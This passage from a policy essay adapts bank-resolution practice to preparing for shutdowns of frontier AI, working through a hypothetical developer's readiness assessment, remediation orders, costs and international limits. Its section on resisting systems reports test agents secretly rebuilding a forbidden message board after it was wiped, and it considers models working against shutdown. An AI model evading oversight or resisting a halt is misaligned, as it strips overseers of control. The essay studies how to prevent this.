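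In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose preparing for a much larger shutdown. Their "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure the world would need to halt frontier AI on demand. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks the current course of AI development is likely to lead to human extinction, and they want a halt that could last for decades. But they argue that even people who disagree should want the ability to halt, just as an authority prepares to resolve a bank it expects to survive. Their paper is a research agenda with about 400 questions, and it leaves much of the design open, including which computers to monitor and what a good emergency plan would contain.

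The campaign group ControlAI proposes licences instead. Developers would need a licence to train a model using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and their applications would have to include shutdown procedures.

### Translating the bank requirements

The table matches the main bank requirements with possible versions for AI. Where it lists no proposal, the AI version is an extrapolation from bank practice that nobody appears to have proposed. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) supplies part of the row on substitutes. The US House of Representatives bill is the AI Kill Switch Act.

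| Requirement for banks | Possible version for AI | Published proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Separable companies | Deployments and customer groups that the developer can stop separately | In part: the US House of Representatives bill |
| Capital and cash in advance | Money for a wind-down | None |
| | Secure custody of the model | In part: the same bill, which requires developers to preserve the weights |
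| Operational continuity | Tested substitutes for critical customers | Perez and Shelby |
| Graded assessments | Grades for how well customers could cope with a shutdown | None |
| Power of direction | Orders to prepare, with deadlines and an appeal | None; Perez and the bill cover emergency orders |

Separability helps with AI, but less than it does with banks. In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw two models from everyone because it couldn't separate users by nationality. Lindow could prepare for a narrower order by making its model stoppable for specific customers, countries and types of use. Officials could then cut off agents with internet access while leaving a hospital's note-summarising system running.

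Structural separation is of limited use here because every deployment runs the same weights. A bank's healthy subsidiary may have none of the bad loans that ruined its parent, but a fault in Lindow's weights would be in every copy. Moving the critical customers to a separate company would therefore help in a bankruptcy but do almost nothing about a fault in the weights.

Keeping the weights would preserve evidence for investigators and let Lindow restore the service after a repair, but somebody could steal them. The bill would require Lindow to preserve the weights but doesn't specify who should guard them, or who would pay if the company went bankrupt.

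Requiring substitutes is the most promising bank practice to adapt for AI shutdown, and Shelby best explains what would count as a substitute. A customer's dependence on a model is "substitutable" if the customer could adopt another model with acceptable effort, "degradable" if the customer could fall back on something simpler, such as staff or fixed rules, and "irreducible" if the customer could do neither. A bank that starts using a model to spot suspicious payments and scraps its old rules for doing so may have made its dependence irreducible without noticing.

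Shelby says a documented fallback with no staff or money is "not a control". A company whose chatbot answers most queries, for example, still needs enough people in its call centre to take over. Shelby also warns that a failing model may keep answering on time while its answers get worse, so customers have to decide in advance how many errors should make them switch.

Perez and Shelby disagree about whether the law already requires such fallbacks. Perez finds that no continuity law requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI, and cites American rules for health data, electricity and banks. Shelby argues that British financial firms must already keep disruption to important services within set limits, whatever technology fails, and that EU law requires something similar. Both could be largely right, since they discuss different places and industries, and a British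 bank may already have a duty that an American hospital doesn't.

### A hypothetical assessment of Lindow

Seventy percent of Lindow's critical customers have a tested substitute, so on average they look fairly well prepared. An assessor would also need to know what would happen to the rest. Borrowing the Single Resolution Board's method, the assessor would rate the impact of a sudden shutdown on each customer and that customer's progress toward a substitute.

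| Impact of a sudden shutdown | Tested substitute | Untested substitute | No substitute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 12 | 8 | 90 |
| Medium | 80 | 25 | 10 | 115 |
| Low | 60 | 25 | 10 | 95 |
| Total | 210 | 62 | 28 | 300 |

An ambulance service that uses the model to decide which calls are most urgent might be a high-impact customer. A payment company that uses it to answer shops' questions about blocked payments might be medium-impact, because a few days' delay would be expensive but bearable. A water utility that uses it to write maintenance reports would be low-impact.

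The assessor then grades the gaps, again with the Board's terms.

| Impact | Untested substitute | No substitute |
|---|---|---|
| High | Shortcoming | Severe shortcoming |
| Medium | Area to be further enhanced | Shortcoming |
| Low | No material issue | Area to be further enhanced |

Lindow's overall grade is "severe shortcoming" because eight high-impact customers have no substitute. They are fewer than 3 percent of the total, but an official who expected eight ambulance services to lose their way of sorting calls would probably hesitate to order a shutdown. The assessor doesn't choose the worst grade, "impediment", because Lindow can close the gap within months and officials could still order a shutdown if the danger were great enough.

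No American authority has the power to order Lindow to close the gap. If one did, it could follow the British procedure for banks by sending Lindow a notice and giving it four months to propose its own remedy. Suppose Lindow offers to send all 90 customers a guide to choosing another model. A guide doesn't show that anyone can switch, so the authority rejects the offer and gives an order. The order deals with the most serious obstacles first, as the Bank of England does.

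| Deadline | What Lindow has to do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Accept no new high-impact customer without a tested substitute |
| 1 month | Warn the 35 low-impact customers that the model may stop without notice |
| 3 months | Help the 20 high-impact customers pass a 24-hour test with Lindow's model switched off |
| 9 months | Do the same for the 35 medium-impact customers |
| 12 months | Repeat the test with many customers switching on the same day |

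If a new substitute costs $2 million and testing an existing one costs $500,000, the order costs $54.5 million. Including the low-impact customers would add $32.5 million and do little to make a shutdown easier, so it would be hard to justify. Banning Lindow from serving critical customers would be worse, because it would cause some of the disruption the order is supposed to prevent.

Lindow can't force an ambulance service to take part in a test, but if a customer refuses, Lindow has to tell that customer's regulator. For an ambulance service, a suitable substitute might be an older version of Lindow's model. That would work if the new version had a fault the old one lacked, but not if someone had broken into Lindow's computers and tampered with both.

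Lindow could appeal. The ban on new high-impact customers would apply during the appeal, since the gap might otherwise widen, but the other measures would wait for the result. An emergency order to stop the model would have to take effect before any appeal, as it would under the House bill. The short expiry date that Perez proposes would then be important, because a company could lose most of its customers while waiting for a court ruling.

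### Who could assess a developer

Several groups could do part of this work. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, six companies agreed that each should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Perez points out that the accord is voluntary and doesn't mention halting an AI system. An auditor could still check whether Lindow's list of critical customers was complete, if Lindow asked.

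Anthropic and OpenAI have also committed to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to let independent evaluators work inside the laboratories with the same access as employees and a right to publish. These evaluators would be well placed to observe a shutdown drill. But their position depends on a contract with the company, and they couldn't order it to fix any problems they found.

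Connecticut will run a pilot from 2027 to 2030 in which the state may approve up to five organisations to check whether AI models meet standards for reducing risk. Developers can choose whether to take part, and the organisations can't demand access from those that don't. The state can't use the results in its own enforcement cases.

Mehta suggests that, at the federal level, the Commerce Department's export control bureau could receive reports from developers and the department's AI testing centre could handle the technical work. Mehta admits that neither has a mandate to require such reports or enforce anything. The testing centre also focuses on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so it would have to learn how hospitals and utilities use AI.

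Britain may have a better starting point. Since 2023 the Treasury has been able to designate "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, and financial regulators oversee them. Shelby reports that commentators expect major AI and cloud companies to be among those designated. The Bank of England is one of those regulators and has experience assessing whether a bank could fail in an orderly way. But it is responsible only for finance, so it couldn't assess how a shutdown would affect services outside finance, such as ambulances.

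There is some agreement that governments need to build this expertise. The campaign group ARI (2026) wants the government to provide independent assurance that developers meet federal safety standards, and OpenAI has called for new institutions able to evaluate frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's review of OpenAI's framework observes that most of what the framework needs to work, including the assessors, doesn't exist yet.

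A bank resolution authority plans, assesses and carries out resolutions, but for AI, dividing these jobs at first would probably be quicker. Evaluators inside the laboratories could test whether the developer can stop its model, and the regulators of hospitals, utilities and banks could test whether their own industries can cope. One public agency would still have to combine the results and give orders, and creating it would take a new law. Rosenbacke and colleagues think voluntary steps can prepare for that law, and note that banking supervision also began as an agreement among banks before it became law. However, the developer with the worst results would have the most reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme.

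### Copies and systems that resist

None of these preparations would stop a copy of the model that Lindow doesn't control. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down AI systems that remain in data centres as relatively straightforward. Once they have spread more widely, it's unclear whether a shutdown is technically possible. The paper's ideas for further research include cutting off parts of the electricity grid.

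This is a serious limit, and it may be decisive for a model whose weights are public. An assessor should give such a model the worst grade for shutdown. For a model like Lindow's, the developer should protect the weights from theft, and the assessment should cover their security. Tested substitutes would still make it easier to shut down the copies Lindow controls, which may be doing most of the harm.

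A model might also work against the shutdown. OpenAI had a mild version of this problem in 2026, when agents in its tests communicated through a message board they weren't supposed to have. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI wiped the board and rebuilt the service the agents had been using, but the agents built a new board within days of the tests restarting.

Perez argues that an agent shouldn't be able to decide whether an order is valid or to disable the mechanism that carries it out. Some researchers would go further and design processors that shut down unless someone regularly renews their authorisation.

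These measures should work against current agents if companies apply them carefully. It's harder to be confident about later agents. A bank's computers don't try to defeat a resolution exercise, but a more capable model might notice a weakness that the last test missed. Lindow would therefore have to repeat its tests for every important new model, and even a perfect result for one model would be weak evidence about the next model.

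### Several providers and several countries

Suppose 130 of the 210 tested substitutes use a model from the same rival company. If officials had to stop both models, only 80 of the 300 critical customers would still have a working substitute. The rival might also be unable to serve 130 new customers at once, even if each had switched successfully on its own. Shelby observes that individual firms can't see this kind of shared dependence, so the hypothetical order ends with a test in which many customers switch together.

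Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that resolution may suit the failure of one unusual bank, but that a general panic calls for tools that reassure the whole system. The nearest equivalent of those tools for AI is a fallback that uses no AI. Perez suggests setting a minimum level of service for each industry, such as enough to sort patients by urgency, authorise payments or keep water running. Staff working from printed instructions would be slower than a second model, but the fault that disabled the first model couldn't affect them. It makes sense to require a fallback without AI for the 90 high-impact customers and let the others rely on another model.

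Another difficulty is that an American order might not reach a server in Ireland or a developer in China. Voluntary cooperation has partly worked before. When the Conficker worm spread between computers in 2008, security companies and the organisations that manage internet addresses worked together to contain it. But one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", according to a review that Perez quotes.

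Barnett and Scher would solve this with an international agreement. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan now covers AI security incidents as well as natural disasters, which provides some common ground. But the plan is evidence that China is preparing for its own emergencies, not that it would help with an American one. Substitutes have a practical advantage because a country can prepare its own hospitals and utilities for the loss of a foreign model without anyone else's permission.

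### Cost, misuse and paperwork

A large developer could afford the $54.5 million order. If Lindow's annual revenue were $10 billion, the order would cost about half a percent of it. Customers would probably bear the larger cost, because they would have to keep paying people to practise work that the model normally does. Many organisations adopt AI to avoid that expense.

Limiting the duty to critical services would reduce the total cost. Customers would also benefit from the spending, because a substitute is just as useful when the model fails by accident or its developer goes bankrupt. Developers might refuse to serve hospitals if the law made them pay all the costs, so sharing the costs between developers and customers would be sensible.

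A government could also misuse the power to stop a model, either to punish a company it disliked or to help a competitor. This worry is reasonable because the order against Anthropic in June 2026 came without a published finding of danger. Making shutdowns less harmful could also make officials more willing to order them. Requiring each order to have written reasons, an early expiry date and a quick appeal would limit the damage, though a court might still defer to claims about national security.

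Keeping orders to prepare separate from orders to stop would help. Requiring ambulance services to test a substitute for Lindow's model gives nobody a new power to switch the model off. It also protects them if an official uses an existing power badly.

Finally, shutdown plans could become mere paperwork, as Gould says living wills have. Zhang (2026) writes that nobody seemed to bother with living wills in the panic of March 2023. Oxford Law Blogs suggests this is because regulators are unlikely to try an untested tool during a bank run. An official facing a dangerous AI model might be just as reluctant to rely on an untested shutdown plan.

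The best answer is to assess developers and their customers mainly by how they perform in tests. These tests can be more realistic for AI than for banks. Lindow can cut off a customer for 24 hours, see what breaks and then restore the service, whereas nobody can cancel a healthy bank's bonds to practise a bail-in. The first tests should be short and take place at quiet times, with staff ready to end them if a patient is at risk. Some later tests should last for weeks, because an ambulance service that copes well for a day may run out of trained people by the second weekend.
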